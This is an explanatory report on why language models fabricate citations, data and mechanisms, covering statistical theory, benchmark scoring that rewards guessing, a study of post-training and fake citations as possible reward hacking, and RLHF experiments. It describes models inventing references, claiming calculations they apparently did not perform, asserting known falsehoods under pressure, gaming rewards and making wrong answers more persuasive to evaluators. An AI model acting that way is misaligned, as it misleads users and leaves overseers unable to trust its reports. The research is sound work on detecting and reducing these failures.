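# Fabricated citations and invented evidence behind confident AI claims

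## What invented evidence is, and why it matters most for claims that contradict experts

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes support a claim with made-up evidence. An answer may cite an article that nobody wrote, or report a figure from a study that nobody ran, in the same confident tone as when the evidence is real. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists this among the risks of generative AI and warns that made-up logic or citations can lead people to trust an answer they shouldn't. The harm is usually small when everybody already accepts the claim, but much greater when the claim is new or contradicts what specialists think, because the reader then has little else to judge it by.

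### How a reference can appear without any lookup

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The system then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers first train the model to predict text on a very large body of writing, which produces a *base model*. They then use *post-training* to teach the model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Neither stage gives the model a catalogue of publications to consult.

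References are easy to invent because they follow strict conventions: surnames, a year, a title in the vocabulary of the field, a journal and a volume. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that large models rarely misspell words or leave brackets open, because those patterns are consistent, whereas no pattern predicts an arbitrary fact that rarely appears in the training text. A citation's format is a consistent pattern, but whether the cited work exists is an arbitrary fact, so a model can format every citation correctly and still cite works that don't exist.

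In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's own doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third from MIT in 2007. Any of these could be a real dissertation in machine learning, but all three had the wrong title and year.

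*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts research on the inner workings of models for non-experts, points out that a chatbot without lookup tools generates correct answers the same way it generates invented ones, by predicting text from patterns in its training. If it says it is "99%" sure, that figure is predicted text too.

Both kinds of answer may lack *grounding*. A statement is grounded when it depends on a source, dataset or derivation that exists and supports it, so even a true statement can be ungrounded. *Retrieval* lets a model search documents or the web before or while it answers. This gives the model material to ground its answer in, but does not guarantee that the answer will be grounded. According to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), a model connected to a database may still garble the bibliographic details as it processes the search results.

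### Three faults in a citation

A *fabricated citation* refers to a work that does not exist. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 faulty references from papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One credits "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article on avatars in virtual environments and gives a journal volume and page numbers, but that volume contains no such article.

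A *corrupted citation* refers to a real work but gets details wrong, such as the authors, the year or the identifier (a code, such as a DOI, that leads to the record of one work). Ansari describes a reference to a real paper on reasoning tests that omits two of its authors, adds someone who did not write it and names the wrong conference. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models to supply a missing reference for passages from biomedical papers. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics, so the link would have led to a real but unrelated article. When author lists were wrong, the first author was usually right and the co-authors were invented, so checking only the first name would not catch the error.

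An *unsupporting citation* refers to a real work that does not say what the writer cites it for. Every bibliographic detail can be correct.

Two checks expose these faults. An *existence check* means looking up whether the work exists and matches its stated details, and software can do much of it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, observe that references, unlike most model outputs, have a definite correct value for each field, recorded in publishers' databases. A *support check* means reading the work to see whether it supports the claim, which takes far longer and often needs a specialist. Topaz and colleagues did not attempt it, noting that it requires expert review.

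The line between fabricated and corrupted references is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Another of Ansari's references lists nine authors who did publish together in 2020, but its title, volume and page range are all wrong. Ansari classifies it as partly corrupted. Topaz and colleagues would probably count it as fabricated, because they apply that label when a reference's title matches no paper in four bibliographic indexes. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of the literature on computing education, is stricter and counts a reference as fabricated only if it contains verifiably false details and repeated manual searches have failed to find the work. Omitted authors or a missing venue do not count if the rest is correct. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference checking, likewise allows for the normal difference in year between a preprint and its final version.

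All of this affects the *fabrication rate*, the share of references, answers or papers that contain a fabrication. The choice of denominator also affects it, particularly when models sometimes decline to answer or to supply a reference (*abstention*). If a model receives 100 requests, declines 50 and invents 10 of the 50 references it supplies, its fabrication rate can correctly be given as either 10% of requests or 20% of references.

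### Invented data and invented mechanisms

There is no comparable registry for checking evidence other than references. *Invented data* are figures that don't come from any measurement or dataset. An *invented mechanism* is a causal explanation that no observation or derivation supports. Invented mechanisms are often harder to check than invented data, because each step may be true even though nobody has shown that the steps connect.

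In this example, both the claim and its evidence are invented. A chatbot tells a user that afternoon naps cause hearing loss because they reduce blood flow in the inner ear, which damages the cells that detect sound. It adds that a study of 12,000 people found a hazard ratio of 1.4, meaning that at any given time the nappers were developing hearing loss at 1.4 times the rate of the others. The answer ends with two references to journal articles.

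| Part of the answer | How it could be made up | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism: reduced blood flow in the inner ear | The model composed a chain of plausible steps that ends at the conclusion | A search for measurements of inner-ear blood flow during naps; a test of what else the mechanism would imply |
| The figure: a hazard ratio of 1.4 in 12,000 people | No such study exists, or a real study measured something else | Tracing the number to a table in a study or to the dataset itself |
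| The first reference | The article does not exist, or exists with other authors or another identifier | An existence check |
| The second reference | The article is real but concerns naps and heart disease, and nobody in it had a hearing test | A support check; an existence check would find nothing wrong |

A reader can test the proposed mechanism without searching for sources. If an hour of sleep after lunch starves the inner ear of blood, eight hours at night should do more harm, and the answer doesn't explain why night sleep would be exempt. To judge the hazard ratio of 1.4, the reader would need to know how long the study followed people and whether the nappers were older, since age alone could produce a ratio that size. Even a genuine ratio of 1.4 would show an association without establishing its cause.

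The table leaves out the claim itself because showing that its support is fabricated does not refute it. A true claim can have a fabricated reference. The checks establish how much the offered evidence adds, which for the nap claim could well be nothing.

### Confabulation, lying and ordinary error

*Confabulation* means producing invented content as if it were known, whatever the intent. The more common word is "hallucination". *Confabulation* (2024) prefers the newer term because it does not suggest that a model has sensory experiences and better conveys a lack of malice. Neither word is ideal, as both come from psychiatry, and usage varies. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves "confabulation" for errors that persist whatever one changes when asking, which it attributes to absent or inaccessible knowledge. It calls errors that a model makes despite having the relevant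 information "semantic illusion". The broad sense is more practical here because invented evidence could arise either way, and a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell which.

Lying requires more than inventing evidence. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the speaker knows the right one. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) draws on psychology to define deception more fully, as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. If a model learned nothing about naps and hearing in training, its answer about them is not a lie under either definition. The answer could arguably be called a lie if the same model, asked plainly, said it knew of no link between them, and then asserted one because its instructions told it to.

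Indifference to the truth lies between the two. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true, and counts hallucination as one form of it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case that fits, in which researchers asked the company's model Claude for the cosine of a large number. Claude claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one when they traced the model's internal activity. Their tools capture only a fraction of that activity, so they may have missed the calculation. But Claude probably guessed and then described a procedure that had not taken place, which would make this a small instance of invented evidence.

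*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) treats lying and hallucination as distinct phenomena. Reducing one need not reduce the other, so a more honest model may not cite more accurately. In September 2026 Anthropic described its model Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, because in some circumstances it more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. That description concerns how the model uses knowledge it has, and is little evidence of how often it invents a reference when it has none.

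Ordinary error also differs from invented evidence, because it has a source. Somebody who copies a publication year wrongly had the paper, and the mistake can be corrected by checking it. A model that repeats a falsehood from its training text also has a source, if a bad one. Even a reference to a paper that doesn't exist can come from a source. Ansari traced one to the first version of an earlier paper, since corrected, and suspects that a model had learned it there. This may be uncommon. Topaz and colleagues had models supply references for 50 passages that had been published with fabricated ones. The models' references bore little resemblance to those in print, and when the models fabricated references, they mostly made up new ones.

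### Why claims against consensus are the hard case

Suppose the chatbot had said that loud noise damages hearing and had attached a fabricated reference. The reference would be worthless, but the reader could confirm the claim in any textbook or with any audiologist. The reader can't check the claim about naps this way. If experts have never considered it, there is no settled body of knowledge to compare it with. If they reject it, the reader would have to trust the chatbot's evidence over theirs to believe it. Either way, the only support for the claim is the references, the figure and the mechanism that the chatbot supplied.

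Probability theory puts this more exactly. Evidence changes the odds of a claim according to the rule

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

Suppose a reader gives the nap claim a 1 in 100 chance of being true before seeing any support, and a real study with the stated result would be ten times as likely to turn up if the claim were true as if it were false. Learning of such a study should raise the chance to about 9 in 100. But if the model would have written the same figure and references whether or not the claim was true, the last term equals 1 and the chance stays at 1 in 100. Invented support also changes nothing for the claim about loud noise, which might start at 99 in 100, and the reader is still right to believe it. Mistaking invented support for real support can therefore do far more damage with the nap claim than with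 the loud noise claim.

Failure to find confirmation is also harder to interpret. It would be very surprising if a search found nothing on noise and hearing, but finding nothing on naps and hearing is what one would expect whether the model made the claim up or the claim is a real discovery. Any literature on a new claim is likely to be thin and recent, and Rao and Callison-Burch found that models describe recent papers less accurately than famous ones, even with web search switched on. A specific, well-referenced answer may also persuade readers more than a vague one, though measuring how much more would take experiments on readers.

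Some claims that contradict the experts are true, so rejecting them all to avoid being misled would be a mistake. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, when most doctors blamed stress and excess acid. They were right, and received a Nobel Prize in 2005. Other researchers could test the claim by looking for the bacterium in tissue from their own patients and seeing whether the ulcers stayed away after antibiotics removed it. The nap claim would deserve the same consideration if its references led to a real study that measured hearing. Until somebody checks the references, the claim deserves about as much belief as it would without them.

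Several kinds of evidence help in judging how much to trust such answers. Statistical theory can explain why a model guesses at rare facts, and experiments on training, prompts and model internals can test what makes it guess more or less often. Measured rates show how often each citation fault occurs for particular models and tasks. Tests with false claims show whether a model will build a case for something untrue, while case reports show what happened to real claims of discovery once people checked them. Court and publication records show what human reviewers missed, but only where somebody later caught it. Experiments on readers measure the effect on belief, and trials of checking methods show how much invented evidence a method catches and what it misses.

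## Statistical theory: why models invent rare facts instead of declining

A model that has never read a person's date of birth often gives a date instead of declining to answer. Statistical theory offers two explanations. Learning to predict text makes a base model more likely to guess when it lacks a fact. Developers then compare models on tests that usually give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores higher.

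### From writing text to judging it

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies arbitrary facts, which a model can only recall or guess, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday.

Their proof relies on *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability appear, on average, about that often in real text. Suppose 20% of real statements about birthdays concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. About 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements will then give birthdays that aren't in that text. The training text doesn't show which of these are true, and the possible false birthdays vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

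Kalai and colleagues generalised the result in 2025 by comparing generation with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from real text and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. A base model can take this test without further training because it already assigns every statement a probability. If there are E plausible errors, the model accepts a statement when its probability is above 1/E and rejects it otherwise. For any base model,

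error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold.

The factor of 2 comes from how the test weights its statements. Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but a model that wrongly accepts it must generate it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice that share. A model that wrongly rejects a true statement has given it too little probability. If the model is calibrated, the missing probability must go to other statements below the threshold, most of which are false.

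Standard training keeps δ small because it adjusts the model to improve its predictions. If the model put too much or too little total probability on the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions.

### The birthday example

Using this result requires an estimate of how much real text concerns facts that the model has never seen. The *singleton rate* provides this estimate by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data by the number of training examples. If eight of ten birthday statements are about Einstein and the other two are each about a different stranger, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. Alan Turing showed that this share estimates the chance that the next statement will be about somebody new. The model may have memorised the two strangers' birthdays, but they still indicate how many other strangers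 are missing from its training data.

The 2025 theorem allows for questions and for "I don't know" as a valid answer. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. A birthday in a fixed format has 364 wrong answers. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%. With only a million examples the third term grows to 11.8% and the bound falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that, with 100 million examples, would make errors on no more than about 20% of questions, so the bound can't be much higher.

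The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and that the answer can be written in only one way. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users ask about each person as often as that person appears in the training text. Real training text contains many errors, which would probably make a model do worse. A user who asks only about obscure people would also see a much higher error rate than 18%.

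The formula also shows why a base model doesn't decline to answer. A model that answered "I don't know" about everybody missing from its training text would make no errors, but its δ would be at least 18 percentage points. People who write about somebody's birthday usually know the date, and a model that imitates their writing will supply a date too. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because the model learns how often writers decline, which may have little to do with which facts the model has learned.

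In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film records and varied the share that appeared only once (the singleton rate). As this rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The gap between 100% and 50% is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose.

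Miao and Kearns then trained small language models on invented biographies. In one model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training made the model overconfident about those examples and cut false statements by roughly 40%. This fits the theory, in which miscalibration can lower the error rate. But in two other models, late repetition increased false statements, and only early repetition helped. They found the size of the effects too unstable to treat the formula as an equation. The experiments support the direction of the relationship, but they used small models and artificial data, and Kalai and Vempala themselves reviewed the paper.

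### Are references like birthdays?

A paper's authors, year, title and identifier also look like arbitrary facts. An identifier has far more possible wrong values than the 364 for a birthday, so a guess will almost never be right. If a paper on an obscure question is rarely mentioned, the theorem would seem to predict fabricated references directly.

Kalai and Vempala, however, see "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles". They argue that authors and publishers want attention for their work, so even an uncited paper tends to appear on CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, except perhaps for very recent papers. They suspect instead that models lack the capacity to store so many details. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*,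 the *Nature* version of the 2025 paper, likewise suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

If even the best possible settings of a model leave it poor at judging validity, it must also make errors when it generates text. Older models that predicted each word from only the previous two are a simple example. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" in both cases. Averaged over the two sentences, it will be wrong at least half the time. A large model may similarly fail to keep millions of identifiers apart, even if each one appeared several times in its training data.

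The argument that references are well publicised is convincing for titles, but less so for findings. Users usually want a paper that supports a particular claim, and an index can list a paper without describing its findings. The link between an obscure finding and its source might appear once in the training text, or never, even when the title appears ten times. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which lowers the counts. Neither paper measures the singleton rate for titles or for these links, so it remains unclear how much missing facts and poor storage each matter.

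References also break the assumption that facts are independent. People publish repeatedly with the same colleagues, and journals specialise. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their assumptions may fail for facts with mild patterns like these. Such patterns can help a model pick plausible co-authors and a suitable journal, which may be why invented references often look right to a specialist.

### Why guessing pays

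Post-training could teach a model to decline when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 0.3 chance of being right averages 0.3 points if it answers and gets 0 if it declines. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever there is any chance of being right.

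A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model with confidence p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty as 2, which is a misprint; the *Nature* version has 3.) The model with confidence 0.3 now expects 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points from answering, so it should decline.

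Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts. Many benchmarks also use language models as graders, which sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct, according to the *Nature* version. A model trained on such graders' scores could learn that an elaborate invention scores higher than a short one.

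The scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while its GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, 20.8% incorrectly and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but subtracting one point for each error gives it −56.2 per hundred questions, compared with −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its lower accuracy had come from declining to answer rather than from knowing less.

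This comparison also counts against a strong version of the argument. Developers had evidently trained GPT-5-mini to decline most of these questions even though popular benchmarks gave no credit for it. The mathematics shows which behaviour maximises a score, but not how far post-training actually maximises it. Kalai and colleagues reply that benchmark results influence the choice of data, architecture and algorithm throughout development, even if nobody trains on the benchmarks directly. That is plausible, but testing it would require changing the incentive while keeping the model's knowledge the same.

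One proposal is for benchmark questions to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model knows when to guess. In a trial on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, each model answered twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. With no stated penalty, this check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%. With the scoring rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty above zero. Every model's score also improved at zero penalty, but there the researchers used a different check, which picked the better of the two answers and never declined.

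Stating the penalty nearly always made the models decline more often, but not often enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so each would have done better by declining every question. Users also rarely state a penalty, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so good behaviour under stated rules may not carry over to ordinary use.

### What the results leave out

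Kalai and colleagues reject other writers' conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in the sense that the theorem requires. The lower bound therefore applies to base models and to any later model that stays calibrated. Post-training can break that calibration, as it did for GPT-4 in OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions. Most people use post-trained chatbots, for which the bound gives no minimum fabrication rate.

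Retrieval weakens the bound further, because a model that can look up a birthday doesn't need it in its training data. Kalai and colleagues reply that the scoring argument still holds, since a model whose search finds nothing still gains by guessing. Reasoning before answering helps with questions whose answers can be worked out. For example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably counted the letters in a word where its non-reasoning counterpart failed. Reasoning can't supply a missing birthday, though it may help a model detect that the birthday is missing. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 still hallucinated, but significantly less, especially when reasoning.

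The theory also counts any answer that contains a falsehood as one error, whether it has one wrong year or five invented studies. The bound therefore can't predict how many references in a long answer will be fabricated.

*Innovation* (2026) separates whether a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from how often it must, and derives further lower bounds on the rate. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) uses a different model of learning, in which an algorithm sees an endless sequence of examples from an unknown language and must produce new valid sentences. If the algorithm is allowed to keep making errors forever, even vanishingly rare ones, it can succeed on collections of languages that it could not otherwise handle. This suggests that banning all errors can narrow a system's range, although a result about endless sequences of examples gives no error rate for a real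 chatbot.

### Obscure truths and false claims

These results don't imply that models invent support more often for false claims than for true but obscure ones. The singleton rate measures how often training text mentions facts of a given kind. A model asked for a study of naps and hearing loss has nothing to recall if no such study exists, and may have nothing to recall if the study barely appears in its training text. It can then decline or guess, and a guess would almost certainly be a fabricated reference.

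A model could even fabricate fewer references about popular falsehoods than about obscure truths, because its training data contains many real papers about the falsehoods, including papers that refute them. Measurements are needed to establish whether models do fabricate more references on obscure topics.

The bound is also uninformative when the question is only whether the claim is true. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the term 2/E equals 2 and the lower limit falls below zero. For an identifier or a hazard ratio, with thousands of possible wrong values, the term is close to zero. A model may therefore be right that a claim is true and still have to guess every supporting detail.

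## Experiments on training, prompts and model internals

Researchers can show in theory that guessing earns a higher score than not answering under most scoring rules, but they need experiments to find out whether post-training makes models invent more references. They can test this by comparing the same model before and after post-training. They can also change the wording of a request without changing the model, or measure and alter the model's internal activity.

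*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) combined several of these approaches. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. If the people or programs that rate answers during training favour references but never look them up, an invented reference raises the score as much as a real one. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing his predictions and analysis plan before collecting the answers.

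### What happens when a user asks for references

The 900 questions include 300 each on US federal court decisions, academic papers and medical research. In each field, 100 questions are about well-known works, 100 are about real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and 100 are about something that does not exist. For the last group, Naboulsi searched four databases and rejected any question that came too close to a real work.

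He put the questions to twelve *checkpoints*, which are saved versions of a model from different points in its training. They came from three families of open-weight models, which anybody can download: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family included a base model and three post-trained versions. Every checkpoint answered every question with each of four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers.

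Software looked up the 40,840 references in bibliographic and legal databases, and a language model with web search then reviewed those the databases had not confirmed. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated reference. A wrong year did not make a reference count as fabricated, but an identifier that led to a different real work did, so the totals include some corrupted citations. They don't cover unsupporting citations, because the reviewing model was instructed not to judge whether a work supported the claim.

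Asking post-trained checkpoints for at least two academic citations raised the probability of a fabricated answer from 34.2% to 73.7%, according to a statistical model that accounts for differences between questions and between checkpoints. The raw shares were 39.5% and 68.9%. In the three base models, the same request lowered the probability from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because the models stopped citing anything.

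A request for references might also produce a longer answer, with more room for invention. To test this, one prompt asked for at least three substantial paragraphs without mentioning sources. Post-trained checkpoints fabricated 28.4 percentage points less often under this prompt than when asked for citations, so length alone does not explain the increase. In an earlier pilot on a single commercial model, the long-answer prompt had led to slightly more fabrication than the request for citations, and Naboulsi had committed in advance to reporting a clear result in that direction as evidence against his hypothesis.

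The table gives the raw share of answers with a fabricated reference, with base and post-trained checkpoints together.

| Prompt | Well-known works | Obscure works | No such work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 16.2% | 29.4% | 55.0% |
| Asks for at least two citations | 44.9% | 50.9% | 60.8% |
| Asks for a long answer | 13.8% | 30.3% | 68.1% |
| Prefers admitted uncertainty to a wrong citation | 11.4% | 8.2% | 13.9% |

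When given the question alone, models fabricated references more often for obscure works than for famous ones, as expected if they guess when they can recall little. Asking for citations had the largest effect on famous works, nearly tripling the fabrication rate. This may be because the prompt required two references, and a model that could recall the famous one might have to invent the other. The last prompt told models to say plainly if they weren't certain that a source existed. Only 32% of answers to that prompt contained any reference, compared with 68% for the question alone.

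The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Under the original plan, Naboulsi accepted every reference that the databases had confirmed, but 8 of the 20 he checked by hand were fabricated. He then had the reviewing model examine 6,852 more references, and the figures above include that correction. Without it, asking for citations raises the probability in post-trained checkpoints from 31.7% to 57.2%, and the difference from the long-answer prompt shrinks to 12.6 points.

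Even after the correction, the measurements depend on an imperfect reviewer. In a sample of 150 references that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the automated process caught 78% of the fabricated ones, and 78% of those it called fabricated really were. Partway through the study, the reviewing model became more likely to call references fabricated, for reasons he could not establish. The shift had no detectable link with training stage. Most tests found no link with the prompt either, but one did, and that link came entirely from the prompt that encouraged admitting uncertainty. The paper is a preprint, and Naboulsi, its sole author, labelled every reference in the hand checks himself.

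### A rise on every kind of question

Naboulsi's main prediction was that if training rewarded fabrication, fabrication would rise most steeply on the obscure works, where a source exists but the model has probably not memorised it. He reasoned that a model is about equally unable to produce a correct reference for an obscure work and for one that doesn't exist, so if inability alone caused fabrication, the two kinds of question should give similar results.

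Fabrication rose about as steeply on the well-known works as on the obscure ones. On the obscure works, its modelled probability rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% at the final stage. On the well-known works, each stage of post-training multiplied the odds of fabrication (the probability that an answer is fabricated divided by the probability that it isn't) by about 2.4. The multiplier for obscure works was 1.09 times as large, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.21. That interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the predicted concentration of the increase in obscure works did not appear.

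After seeing this null result, Naboulsi noticed that running only twelve of the 23 planned checkpoints had given him a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he expected, below his 80% minimum. He added three more from the original list, having fixed in advance which ones to collect and when to stop. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance rose to 83%, and the ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.01. If anything, fabrication now rose less steeply on obscure works than on famous ones.

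The larger set is reasonable but not conclusive evidence against the prediction. Naboulsi tested several hypotheses at once, which calls for a stricter significance threshold. At the strictest threshold his plan could impose, the chance of detecting the expected effect was only 69%.

The overall rise also needs careful interpretation, because base models seldom cite sources. Naboulsi's counts allow a comparison of just the answers that contain references. The last column below divides fabricated answers by answers with references, excluding the few whose references were all unverifiable. Each cell gives the base model first and the final version second.

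| Family | Answers with any reference | Answers with a fabricated reference | Fabricated share of answers with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 5.3% → 76.3% | 3.3% → 48.9% | about 64% → 64% |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 21.3% → 80.3% | 9.4% → 52.8% | about 44% → 66% |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 18.7% → 84.2% | 9.0% → 40.7% | about 49% → 48% |

In two of the three families, post-training made the models cite far more often but barely changed how often an answer with references contained a fabricated one. That share clearly rose only in the smaller Tülu model. The comparison is rough, since base models may cite on different questions, but it suggests that much of the increase in fabricated references came from more frequent citing rather than from worse citations. The distinction matters little to someone who asks a chatbot for evidence, because the answer will usually contain references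 either way.

The fifteen-checkpoint set also weakened the contrast between base and post-trained models. When Naboulsi asked for citations, the raw fabrication share of the 72-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much as in post-trained models. He doesn't know why. The rise among post-trained checkpoints, from 35.2% to 74.9%, hardly changed.

### Reward hacking or instruction-following

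Naboulsi answers the question in his title with "possibly, but not proven". His case for reward hacking rests partly on a simple automatic judge that compared answers only by how many references they had, whether the references were formatted correctly, and whether the authors and venues looked plausible. It did not check whether the cited works existed. Given pairs of OLMo answers, one from the base model and one from the final version, it chose the final version 85.8% of the time.

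Almost all of the judge's preference for post-trained answers came from their larger number of references. When both answers had the same number, the judge chose the post-trained one 51.6% of the time. A reward that counts references without checking them would therefore favour post-trained answers, but this doesn't show that any developer used such a reward. The near-even split also doesn't support the idea that a careless judge falls for realistic-looking details.

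Instruction-following explains the same results without assuming that training rewarded fabrication. If a user asks for two citations, a post-trained model that follows instructions will give two, and it will make them up if it can't recall or look up real ones. The long-answer prompt rules out length as the explanation but not compliance, because it didn't ask for citations.

The timing of the increase arguably favours this simpler explanation. Post-training in these families begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Later stages use comparisons between answers and, in the Tülu models, also rewards for answers that a program can check. Most of the rise had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high as in the base models. They were about 17 times as high at each of the two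 later stages. A model can pick up a habit of citing by imitating examples, without any reward. However, the odds did rise further in the later stages, and the example answers could themselves reflect a preference for references.

Separating the explanations would require changing the reward. For example, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same instructions, rewarding one for every reference and the other only for references that exist. If both copies fabricated equally often when asked for sources, instruction-following would be the better explanation.

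These findings may not apply to the leading commercial models. Naboulsi planned to include closed models in the main study but never ran them. The models he tested had between 8 and 72 billion parameters and no web search.

### Human feedback and convincing wrong answers

An older experiment did control the training, although it measured wrong answers in general rather than references. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the same model before and after *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In this method, developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings.

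One task used passages of about 5,000 tokens, each with a question and two possible answers. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, had to choose an answer and argue for it. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to decide which answer was correct. They had three minutes and access to the passage, and earned twice as much for a correct answer. They did not know whether an argument came from the model before or after RLHF.

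When the reward came from a predictor trained on ratings of this kind of argument, approval rose by 6.0 percentage points while accuracy barely changed. The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than choosing at random between the two answers. To see whether wrong answers had become more convincing, the researchers looked at questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Evaluators accepted 41.0% of these wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after.

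The result also held with other rewards. A second version used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts, and acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In a programming task, the reward came from a program's performance on two simple tests, which the researchers chose to imitate how people check code. Ten students had ten minutes to test each program, and their acceptance of wrong answers rose by 18.3 percentage points.

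Evaluators' comments helped explain why the arguments worked. After RLHF, the model defended wrong answers by selecting favourable evidence or inventing it, building consistent but untrue arguments, and using subtle causal fallacies. These faults make an unfamiliar claim hard to judge, and the evaluators missed many of them even with the source text in front of them. But these findings are qualitative, so they don't show how much of the increase came from invented evidence.

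The study is good evidence that rewarding approval can make wrong answers more persuasive when evaluators have little time. But both tasks used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 or early 2024, and evaluators with an hour for each question might have caught more errors. The study also can't settle Naboulsi's question, because a model can learn to argue for a wrong reading of a passage without learning to invent journal articles.

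*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), a later paper that Naboulsi discusses, extends the general finding about rewards. Anthropic researchers trained a model on 80 tasks chosen because it could cheat on them. The model then misbehaved in situations far from those tasks, yet looked as well-behaved as before on many standard evaluations. This resembles the broad rise in fabrication, but Naboulsi treats the parallel as an interpretation, not evidence. The researchers set out to produce the misbehaviour and did not study citations.

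### A signal of fabrication inside the model

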